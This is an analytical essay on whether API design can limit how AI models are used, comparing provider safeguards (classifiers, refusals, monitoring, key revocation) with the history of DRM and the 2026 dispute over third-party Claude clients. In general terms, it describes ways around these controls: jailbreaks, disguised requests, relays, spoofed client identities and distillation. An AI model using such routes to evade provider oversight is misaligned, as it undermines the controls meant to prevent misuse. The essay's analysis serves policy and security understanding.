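# Can API design limit what an AI model is used for?

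## What a provider controls when it serves a model through an API

An application programming interface, or API, is a defined way for one program to make requests of another. A customer's software uses an AI provider's API to send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their strongest models this way, without releasing the model files. What customers or their users do with a model is called its downstream use.

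Providers try to limit uses that do harm, such as writing malware, and uses that hurt their business, such as training a competitor's model on the answers. An API looks like a good place to set these limits because every request passes through the provider's machines. How firm the limits are depends on what the provider can see and change while handling the request.

### The path of a request

The provider decides which endpoints its API has and what each one accepts and returns. An endpoint is an address where a customer's program can request a fixed function, with fixed inputs and outputs. A request can be very short. The sample in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* (March 2023) consists of the endpoint's address, a secret key, the name of a model and a message labelled as the user's. OpenAI's *Your data*, a page of developer documentation, lists more than two dozen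 endpoints, with separate ones for chat, image editing, speech transcription and fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples). The provider can also close an endpoint, as OpenAI did with its video service on 24 September 2026.

The provider's server then checks the key, which ties the request to a paying account. The provider can decide who holds a key, which models it opens and how many requests it allows per minute. These permissions can be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the company's reviewed cyber programme covers one person or service, within one organisation and project, for one model and one product. Knowing the model's name is not enough to gain access. For the model GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also register the network addresses they will call from. Even so, a key cannot establish who is really behind the account. For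 example, a reseller can run a relay, a server that passes customers' requests to a model under accounts that do not belong to those customers.

The software that calls a model may be an official client, meaning the provider's own program for reaching the model, such as the ChatGPT application or OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It may also be a program the customer wrote. Either way, the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that writes its prompts, runs its tools and calls it in a loop. Providers sometimes set different rules for official clients and customers' own software. OpenAI, for example, warns developers that the cyber safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex. By contrast, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets policies for the company's most capable systems that apply wherever those systems are sold, including on other companies' cloud platforms. To treat an official client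 differently, a provider needs a way to recognise it. One candidate is attestation, a signed statement, usually backed by hardware, that identifies the software or device making the request.

The user's text is usually preceded by a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. The provider writes this prompt in its own products, while the customer normally writes it when using the API, though the provider can add its own. OpenAI explained in 2023 that the model still receives the messages and their labels as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. The model therefore needs to have learned to give either the system prompt or the user's text priority over the other.

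Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes several ways a request can fail. A malformed or barred input produces an error code. A safety classifier can end the exchange with a refusal notice. The classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those that look harmful. The main model can also decline in ordinary prose, as it was trained to do. A provider that runs separate classifiers does not have to rely on the model's training alone to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked.

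The classifier step has become elaborate. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, says each refusal can carry a category: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, or a general class for the rest. The company cautions that harmless work can trigger most of these. A refusal may come before any output or partway through an answer. Customers can have a refused request sent to another Claude model if Anthropic permits one for that category, and the system then sends later turns of that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, in the categories where it measures few false alarms, to make large-scale attempts at circumvention more expensive.

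A provider can also check a model's output before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back the start of an answer to a suspect user while it runs further tests, and it shows no text if the answer fails them. OpenAI also warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests, and those that continue past a deadline, usually seven days, lose access to the model. Developers can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to their requests so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and it reminds developers that blocking someone achieves little if that person can open a new account.

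Finally, the provider controls what it logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days, which can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but this removes part of what the provider would use to detect misuse later. Customer confidentiality and misuse detection have conflicted publicly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) announced 30-day retention for its most capable class of models from 9 June. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September the company was backing away, after businesses objected that they could not put sensitive material through the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since turned to systems meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' text in the usual way.

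### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement and developed most of its theory. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interaction without giving them the model itself. Shevlane observes that a trained model is both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore allow certain uses of the tool while keeping the file private.

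Shevlane argues that when a technology has good and bad uses, sharing only some of the information about it does not prevent the bad ones, because no amount of know-how is enough for the good uses only. The example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online had full use of the model, while those who could not replace the code were unable to use it at all. Sharing information also makes it harder to control, because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can pass it on.

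Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. Some are built into the software, such as training that leaves a model unable or unwilling to do something, and others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or could turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls (reproduction controls for short) protect the use controls by stopping users from altering the model, or building their own version of it, to escape the restrictions. The obvious measure is to keep the model's files secret. But a rival can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, so limits on the number of queries belong in this group too.

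A provider can attempt all this with software on the user's own machine. Shevlane lists the techniques then available: time-limited licence keys, encryption of the model's parameters, and ways of making a model break if anyone tries to retrain it. The chapter still calls local deployment an uphill struggle, and the long record of copy protection gives some reason to agree. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator anyone could download, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

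A developer that serves its model from the cloud can monitor use, and so enforce rules that no software could apply by itself. It can also revoke access or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful, and users have no local copy to tamper with. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects revocation to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that still holds the model can at least narrow its scope or take it back. Critics object that this arrangement centralises power in the developer's hands, and Shevlane takes the objection seriously.

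The case for the cloud over local software seems right as a comparison, but it leaves out that a language model's answers are themselves information. Once a set of instructions or a working program has left the server, the provider cannot recall it and the recipient can share it, which are the same two drawbacks that Shevlane finds in published models. Structured access prevents users from altering the model, but they can still disguise what they are asking for or take the answer somewhere the provider cannot see.

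### How OpenAI reviewed applications built on GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI made available through an API in June 2020, was an early test of these ideas. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described the interface as general-purpose, "text in, text out", and gave three reasons for not publishing the model: the API would bring in income, small firms would find such a large model difficult to run, and OpenAI would be able to respond to misuse. In discussing misuse, it acknowledged that it could not predict what people would build.

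OpenAI required every application to pass a production review before going live. It asked developers who the end users were, how risky the product was, how they would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. The last question was especially important because an application that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to abuse. OpenAI suggested restricting such applications by keeping a person in the loop, capping the length of inputs and outputs, or limiting the topic. According to Shevlane, the rules classed extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, disallowed spam, and left writing social media posts to be decided case by case. A chatbot confined to mathematics would probably have passed, while an unrestricted one would not.

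*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021. According to the review form from this period, OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a refusal. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a staff member explained that OpenAI tried to give feedback so that developers could amend a rejected product.

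OpenAI ended pre-launch review in stages, and accounts of the date differ. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for access but kept reviewing applications (OpenAI, 2021). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates the main change to 25 October 2022, when developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting. They instead filled in a registration form and could launch at once, provided they complied with OpenAI's policies and sent identifiers for their end users. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement too. News reports dated the change to March 2023, when OpenAI publicised it in a list of improvements from the preceding six months.

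OpenAI explained the change in a notice that developers copied into another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company expected monitoring to prevent misuse better and cause less friction at the start. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", that its monitoring had improved a good deal, and that it preferred investigating suspicious traffic to making developers queue for approval of an idea "in concept". TechCrunch added that the company was under growing pressure to turn a profit and that an automated system could admit more developers.

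The high approval rate is hard to interpret. The review may have caught almost nothing, or it may have influenced developers before they applied, leading them to read the guidelines and propose only what would pass. There is better evidence that the rules set in advance focused on the wrong risks. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study later found that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

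Monitoring moved some of the risk onto developers. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread about the October change, one participant called the new system a sort of self-assessment, and another worried about spending months on a product and learning after launch that it broke the rules. OpenAI still requires prior approval for some uses. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to its models has needed approval, though an application that only uses a model for its own features is exempt. National security and law enforcement uses also need approval.

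### Capability, application and purpose

The GPT-3 rules combined several kinds of limit that are easier to assess separately. A capability limit restricts what the model can do. An application limit restricts the kind of product it can be used in, such as allowing only a mathematics tutor. A purpose limit restricts the reasons people may use its output, as when a provider offers help with computer security only for defence.

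Capability is the most tangible of these, since a tester can check it by trying the task. Anderljung and Hazell note that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 to make the model worse at producing them. But limiting capability can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in 2019, the smaller versions it released were worse at writing convincing fake news, but also at everything else. Shevlane therefore considers model size a very imprecise control.

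A provider can enforce an application limit by judging the text alone. If a service is limited to mathematics, for example, a classifier or a well-instructed model can usually tell that a question about the causes of the First World War is outside the limit. Some cases will be borderline, and some users will disguise one subject as another, but the evidence is still in the text.

A provider often cannot tell the purpose of a request from its text. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. A criminal and the network's own security team might ask this in the same words, and both would use the answer in the same way until they acted on it. The model's developer lacks the context to tell them apart.

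This problem is worse for a general-purpose model than for ordinary software. An endpoint that only transcribes speech rules out nearly every purpose, while one that accepts and returns any text rules out almost none. Legitimate and harmful uses also require some of the same skills, since finding a flaw in a program is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it. Users can state their purpose, but that statement is just more text they have written themselves. In OpenAI's cyber programme, for example, the company approves the customer and then leaves the customer to check that each action stays within what its client authorised.

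Anderljung and Hazell also offer a way to put a price on the difficulty. They call it the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and their formula multiplies two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

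If the product is above 1, the control averts more harm than the value it destroys. As an invented example, if there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and a filter blocks 90% of the misuses and 3% of the legitimate uses, the targetedness ratio is 30. The filter is then worthwhile if the average misuse does more than about 33 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. If misusers and legitimate users send identical text, the filter must treat them alike, so the ratio falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 1,000 times. Harm may well exceed that threshold for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for marketing emails that could double as phishing.

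### Three standards for judging a control

Whether a control "works" depends on who is trying to get round it, so it helps to ask three separate questions.

A restriction stops casual repurposing when it deters people who would use a product for something else if that took no special effort. A tutoring application that declines to write advertising copy meets this standard if most people who ask then give up. The filter in early Stable Diffusion may also have met it for users who never opened the code.

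One test of an API control is whether it delays determined users or makes them spend more time, money or skill to reach their goal. The relevant evidence is how much they spent, how many accounts they lost, and whether the provider had time to notice. Anthropic's charge for refused requests is one control that works this way. Such controls can be worth having even when some users get past them. Anderljung and Hazell grant that some people could escape restrictions on AI systems that predict toxic molecules by training their own models, but argue that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still desirable.

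A far stricter test is whether the API's design prevents the use altogether. A single reliable workaround is enough to fail this test, and a long period without a known failure does not prove that no workaround exists. The test also covers only one provider's model. If an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, can do the same job, users can switch to it even if the provider's barrier is perfect.

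## What copy protection achieved and where it failed

Film studios, record labels and game publishers were trying to limit what customers do with digital products long before AI companies were. They use digital rights management (DRM), which is software or hardware that lets a customer use a work only on the seller's terms. In a typical system, the customer receives an encrypted film or song with a licence that allows, say, playing it on three devices. Attackers have broken most of the well-known systems, but some of the broken ones still made a lot of money for the companies that relied on them. How successful DRM has been therefore depends heavily on whether the aim is to stop casual copying, delay determined copiers or prevent copying altogether.

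Copy protection is fundamentally difficult because the customer has to be able to play the work. Encryption ordinarily protects a message between two people from a third who lacks the key. In DRM, the paying customer is both the intended recipient and the person the seller is guarding against. A player must decrypt a film before showing it, so the key has to be somewhere in a machine that the customer owns and can study indefinitely. Designers can make the key harder to find by burying it in a chip or in deliberately tangled code. But even if the key stays perfectly hidden, the machine has to output the picture and sound, which other equipment can record.

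### Four systems and how they broke

The Content Scramble System, or CSS, encrypted the films on commercial DVDs from about 1996. Makers of licensed players received secret keys to build into their products. Free operating systems such as Linux had no player that could read the discs, and in October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted the discs without a licence. CSS had short keys and no good way to withdraw a leaked key, because the discs and players in people's homes all depended on the same scheme. The body that licensed CSS filed many lawsuits in the United States to stop the program from spreading. Norwegian prosecutors charged Jon Lech Johansen, the only one of the three programmers to become publicly known, and the court acquitted him. By then copies were all over the web. VideoLAN, which develops the VLC media player, still maintains software for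 reading CSS discs and released a new version in July 2026.

DVD sales kept growing for years after the copy protection was broken. Most buyers had a DVD player and no particular wish to copy anything, so the protection still worked well enough for them.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels and technology companies, tried a different design. It wanted to embed an inaudible watermark in recordings so that music players could recognise protected songs and block illicit copies. In September 2000 it began a challenge of about three weeks, publishing samples and offering up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove the marks without spoiling the sound. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported defeating all four watermarks. SDMI suspended its work in 2001 without agreeing on a technology.

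A better watermark might not have rescued the plan. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, gave several reasons to expect any such scheme to fail. A player that checks for watermarks does strictly less for its owner than one that doesn't, so people will buy players that don't check unless the law forbids it. Every player also needs secret information to detect the mark, typically the same in all players, and someone will eventually extract it. Owners can replace a detector that runs in software. The engineers expected a hardware detector to be useless within days of release, while customers expect to keep their equipment for years.

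For HD DVD and Blu-ray, the successors to the DVD, the film and electronics industries built the Advanced Access Content System, or AACS. Its keys were much longer than those of CSS, and if the keys of one player model leaked, the licensing body could revoke them so that the model could not decrypt new discs. From late 2006, hobbyists recovered keys from player software running on ordinary PCs, and by February 2007 they had one that opened essentially every disc on sale. The licensing body revoked the exposed keys in April, and owners of the affected programs had to install an update to watch new films. Attackers had published a replacement key by the end of May. When the news site Digg had tried to remove posts containing the earlier key, users had flooded the site with more.

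Revocation turned one permanent break into a series of smaller ones, each of which took the attackers some work. But it didn't protect discs already sold, and in this case it delayed the attackers by only weeks.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection, or HDCP, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Intel developed it and gave every device its own keys, so that the licensing body could blacklist a compromised device without affecting the others. But all those keys were derived from a single master key, which someone published anonymously in September 2010. Intel confirmed it was genuine. Anyone with the master key could generate valid keys for any number of new devices, so the blacklist was now of little use. Intel replied that a pirate would in practice have to manufacture a chip to use the key, and that it was prepared to take legal action against anyone who did.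 The leak probably affected film piracy less than it would have a few years earlier, because pirates could already copy films straight from the disc.

### Why one break can serve everybody

Biddle and colleagues use the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied works, from file-sharing networks to discs passed among friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) Their argument has three assumptions:

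1. Any widely distributed work will reach some users in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that somebody will always obtain a copyable version. That person may break the lock or get the work before it is locked. Sometimes this takes no skill. Biddle and colleagues note that in 2002 a cable subscriber could record and share programmes with a video-capture card costing about $100. They also observe that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

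This assumption is likely to hold when a product has many customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one buyer in a million has the skill and the will to break a lock, and that five million people buy the product. If the buyers act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000, or about 99.3%. If a stronger lock reduces the rate to one buyer in ten million, the chance falls to about 39%, but it returns to 99.3% if the product sells fifty million copies.

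Once one person has opened a film, demand and fast connections spread it, and the people who receive it don't need to know how the lock worked. The attacker can also pass on the tool. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns from one player works on all the others. CSS is their model case, and the code for DeCSS ended up on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts. A system is strong if each player has different secrets, so that breaking one doesn't help with the next. That limits the spread of the tool, but a film opened on one player will still play anywhere.

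How well copy protection works also depends on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argue that even a sophisticated lock would be useless if everyone could get any work instantly, but that a weak lock would be highly effective if people shared only within isolated circles of friends, because each circle would need its own expert to break the lock. This is why lawsuits against search services helped the record labels somewhat. Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999, kept its songs on users' computers but its index on central servers. Courts could order the company to police that index, and users left when the range of songs shrank.

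The argument covers only goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues exclude military, industrial and personal secrets, and they expect less trouble from corporate customers, who mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks. They also discuss putting a different hidden mark in each buyer's copy so that the seller can trace a leak. This wouldn't block sharing, but people might hesitate to share a file that could identify them. However, a group of buyers could compare their copies and obscure the marks, and in 2002 no court had accepted such a mark as evidence.

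A song with DRM is worth less to the buyer than the same song without it, so stronger protection can push customers towards the pirated copy. Biddle and colleagues therefore advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. The music business eventually did something like this. Apple removed copy protection from the songs in its iTunes store in 2009, and subscription streaming later offered listeners an easier alternative to piracy.

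### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Video games are a good test of whether a temporary lock can pay for itself, because they earn much of their revenue soon after release. Many PC game publishers use Denuvo, which makes a game's code hard to analyse or alter, so pirates struggle to remove the licence check. Biddle and colleagues thought it was easier to tie a program to one computer than to protect a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while film protection must also hide and manage secrets such as keys.

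William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue publishers lose when pirates crack Denuvo copy protection. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, the sample was 86 protected games released on Steam, the main PC games store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann inferred them from data such as the number of new user reviews and active players. He compared cracked games with similar games that were still uncracked.

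A game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with Denuvo intact, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, protection that lasted six weeks instead of failing at once would therefore save the publisher $7.5 million, before subtracting Denuvo's fee. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* summarizes the same results as a fall in revenue over the first twelve weeks of 15% on average, with a median of 20%.

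Such a comparison could mislead if pirates first cracked games whose sales would have differed anyway. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a game was cracked, which makes the estimate more credible, though the games may still have differed in ways the data don't cover. A more serious gap is that every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study measures what an early crack costs a protected game but not how many people refuse to buy protected games at all. Volckmann accepts that some customers strongly dislike the software. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that he sees little reason for publishers to keep it for more than three months.

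Denuvo has fared much worse since the sample ended. In late 2025 pirates produced a bypass that works from deep inside the operating system, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Some players did not want to give an unknown hacker's software that much access to their computers, and DSOGaming noted that users also had to turn off some of Windows' security features. Then a cracker known as voices38 began releasing conventional cracks, which have neither drawback. voices38 released a full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* about six weeks after the game came out on 27 February 2026. Notebookcheck reported that voices38 released five more cracks within about a day on 5 and 6 September, and that a second cracker released a sixth.

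These defeats cost publishers less than it might appear. On Volckmann's figures, six weeks of protection would have saved most of the revenue at risk for *Resident Evil Requiem*, although the earlier bypass will have cost its publisher some sales. The games cracked in September were older, including *Metal Gear Solid V* from 2015, so the cracks should hardly affect their sales. A run of cracks in release week would hurt Denuvo more.

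On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38, whose real name it did not know, in California over 26 cracked games. The cracker replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal". *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reported in October that the court had approved nine requests for identifying data, down from the 46 Denuvo originally sought, and that voices38 had released more cracks. By late November the requests had produced nothing useful, and Denuvo was turning to cryptocurrency services and internet providers, according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). The lawsuit may have had more effect on other people. A group known for the operating-system bypass reportedly shut down in September after a member mentioned the legal risk, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

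### The law behind the locks

Denuvo's suit relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. It generally forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) defines circumvention as decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure is effective if, in its ordinary operation, a user needs information or a process authorised by the owner to gain access, so even weak protection can qualify. In 2000 a federal court applied the law to CSS, whose encryption was weak, and barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing DeCSS.

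The Act also bans trafficking in circumvention tools. This makes sense given the darknet argument, because a few skilled people supply everyone else, and a plaintiff can do more by stopping one of them than by pursuing thousands of users. Someone who breaks a lock may violate the Act even if copyright permits what they then do with the work, according to a law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026).

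Congress provided some permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. The next set will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office plans to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions people asked it to keep, and supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

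The law soon hindered research. In April 2001, shortly before Felten's team was due to present its work on the SDMI watermarks at an academic workshop, the recording industry sent the researchers a letter warning that publication could expose them to legal action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper, then sued for the right to publish it. The industry said it had never meant to sue them, and they presented the work in August. That month, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious weakness in HDCP but would not publish it for fear of legal trouble in the United States. Other researchers published an analysis of HDCP's flaws a few months later, so his decision did not keep them secret from attackers.

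People who test AI systems have raised similar fears. For the 2024 round of exemptions, a coalition asked the Copyright Office to protect research into whether AI models produce biased or otherwise harmful output. Two of its members, a security industry group called the Hacking Policy Council (HPC) and a group of academics, warned in a joint letter that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to discourage good-faith research (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024).

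The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption, mostly on the ground that section 1201 wasn't the obstacle to the research. The researchers had complained of suspended accounts, limits on the number of requests and unannounced changes to the models they were testing. A provider can do all of these things with or without section 1201, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The Office pointed to the researchers' evidence that independent testing concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

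The Office also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. A password or API key requirement is a classic access control, and bypassing it could violate section 1201. But the researchers described signing in with valid credentials and then breaking the provider's terms, or opening a new account after a ban. Most federal district courts that have considered the matter do not count unauthorised use of valid credentials as circumvention. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

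This reasoning is only partly reassuring for researchers, since courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office and providers can still cut researchers off. If the reasoning holds, section 1201 also gives providers little help against a customer who signs in normally and then misuses the model. They have to rely on contracts, other laws and their power to close accounts.

### How a server differs from a lock in the customer's home

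The DVD industry never had that power to close accounts. Unlike the keys in a DVD player, an API key decrypts nothing, and the server can stop accepting it at any moment.

An AI provider can also repair its system for every customer at once. The body behind AACS could protect only new discs, and it needed customers to update their players. When an AI provider learns of a jailbreak, it can change a classifier or the model itself, and the change applies to every customer's next request, whether or not they want it. DeCSS will always open a DVD from 1999. People can share a jailbreak just as easily, and it may work for anyone who copies it, but only until the provider finds a fix, which can take a while.

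Pay television, which Biddle and colleagues also discuss, is closer to an API than DVDs are. A satellite broadcaster may send the same encrypted signal to millions of homes, so one leaked key can put its revenue from all of them at risk, and broadcasters respond by changing the keys every few seconds. Cable companies are safer because they can more cheaply send different signals to smaller groups of customers. An API separates customers further, since each has their own credentials and the server answers each request separately.

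Only controls that run on the server have these advantages. A provider that relies on a secret inside a program it ships to customers, such as an official client, has the same problem as the DVD industry, because customers can take the program apart. Attestation is meant to solve this by using hardware to verify the program.

Customers still receive the model's answers and can keep them. A single answer is a tiny part of what a model can do, whereas a pirated film is the whole product, so someone who wants regular help with a forbidden task usually has to come back and risk detection each time. Distillation, which uses the model's answers to train another model, is one way around this. In other cases, the customer needs only one answer, such as a working piece of malware.

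## Requiring users to go through the provider's own software

Anthropic sells its Claude models in two main ways. Developers can pay for each request through the API and call a model from any program. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price ($20 to $200 on the main individual plans in early 2026) and use the models in Anthropic's own applications. One of these is Claude Code, a coding tool that runs on the customer's computer. It sends the model instructions and parts of a project, runs the commands the model requests, and repeats this until the task is finished. In 2026 Anthropic tried to stop subscribers from using their plans with other developers' scaffolds. The dispute shows how well a provider can enforce a rule about which program calls its model, rather than a rule about what people do with it.

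### Why a provider would insist on one scaffold

The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so customers may not know whether to blame the model or the scaffold. In early 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. According to Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic found three faults in the scaffold and none in the models. One was a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic could trace and fix this because it had written the program. It can't do that for someone else's tool, though VentureBeat noted that users of such tools often blame the model for errors.

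An official client also sends the provider telemetry, data about how the program runs and how people use it. The 12 Grams of Carbon essay *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* counts this data as part of what subscribers give in return for a discount. Anthropic can learn from their transcripts and from which of the model's suggestions they accept or reject.

The same essay estimates that a $200 subscription buys over $1,000 of usage at API prices, or about five times as much per dollar. Zed, which makes a code editor, later estimated that people running agents get 15 to 30 times as much. A provider can afford this discount if most subscribers use only part of their allowance, but a program that runs overnight uses much more of it.

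The scaffold also affects the cost of each task. A server can handle repeated text more cheaply if it reuses earlier work, and some scaffolds arrange their requests to make that easier. A developer quoted in adthal's forum thread *Anthropic blocks third-party tools using Claude Code OAuth tokens* argued that Claude Code and outside tools might therefore cost Anthropic very different amounts. Another participant doubted that this explained the restriction and suspected that Anthropic was trying to lock customers in.

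### What the server can tell about the calling program

The most reliable clue is the type of credential. Claude Code accepts API keys, credentials from cloud platforms, and tokens issued through OAuth, a standard sign-in method that gives a program a token instead of the user's password. Anthropic says the OAuth tokens are for subscribers using its own applications, and that developers building products should use API keys. The server can therefore easily tell a subscription from a pay-per-use account. But the token only identifies whose plan should cover the request, so another program can use it if the subscriber allows it.

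Programs also usually identify themselves when they send a request. But any program can send a false name. VentureBeat reported that tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, identified themselves to Anthropic's server as Claude Code. A secret hidden in the official client would be no safer than the keys in DVD players. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, which let outsiders study the program without taking it apart. Hardware-backed attestation is one attempt to give the server stronger evidence of which program sent a request.

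Finally, the server can check how fast requests arrive, at what hours, in what order, and whether the expected telemetry comes with them. These signs are useful but ambiguous, because a subscriber can set Claude Code itself to work on a schedule or in a loop, and the resulting traffic may look much like that of an outside agent. A detection threshold low enough to catch tools that imitate the official client well will also punish some legitimate customers.

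### Anthropic's attempts to enforce the rule

Users of OpenCode began reporting bans on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic introduced a technical block on 9 January, according to a timeline by Acidbath, a technology blog. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said Anthropic had tightened its "safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said outside tools produced unusual traffic without telemetry, which made it harder to fix bugs, set rate limits and help customers. The company's abuse filters had also banned some accounts by mistake. By 10 January Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, but it kept the block.

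The block immediately disrupted ordinary users, many of whom didn't know that their tool was impersonating another. It did less to stop developers. Within hours, one of them had published a patch that he expected to work "for a while". OpenCode's makers offered their own $200 monthly plan, which reportedly used a business API connection. They also worked with OpenAI, which publicly supported outside tools, and OpenCode soon let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to differ on outside access. According to its documentation, Moltis, another outside tool, offers a login for OpenAI's Codex, but Anthropic has no equivalent for third parties.

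In February Anthropic revised its documentation to say that using a subscription's OAuth token in any other product, tool or service broke its terms. Many developers thought this ended a common practice. Anthropic then said it was only clarifying existing language and would not cancel accounts, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* from Engineer's Codex. Shihipar added that personal use and local experiments were fine but that businesses should use API keys, which left it unclear when an experiment became a product.

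In April, Anthropic took a firmer line, this time mainly against OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents around the clock and lets people direct them through messaging apps. From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw, and Anthropic said other outside tools would follow. Subscribers could still connect these tools to their Claude accounts by paying separately for usage. An email that a subscriber posted on Hacker News (firloop, in *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*) attributed the change to the "outsized strain" on the company's systems. It offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and the option of a refund.

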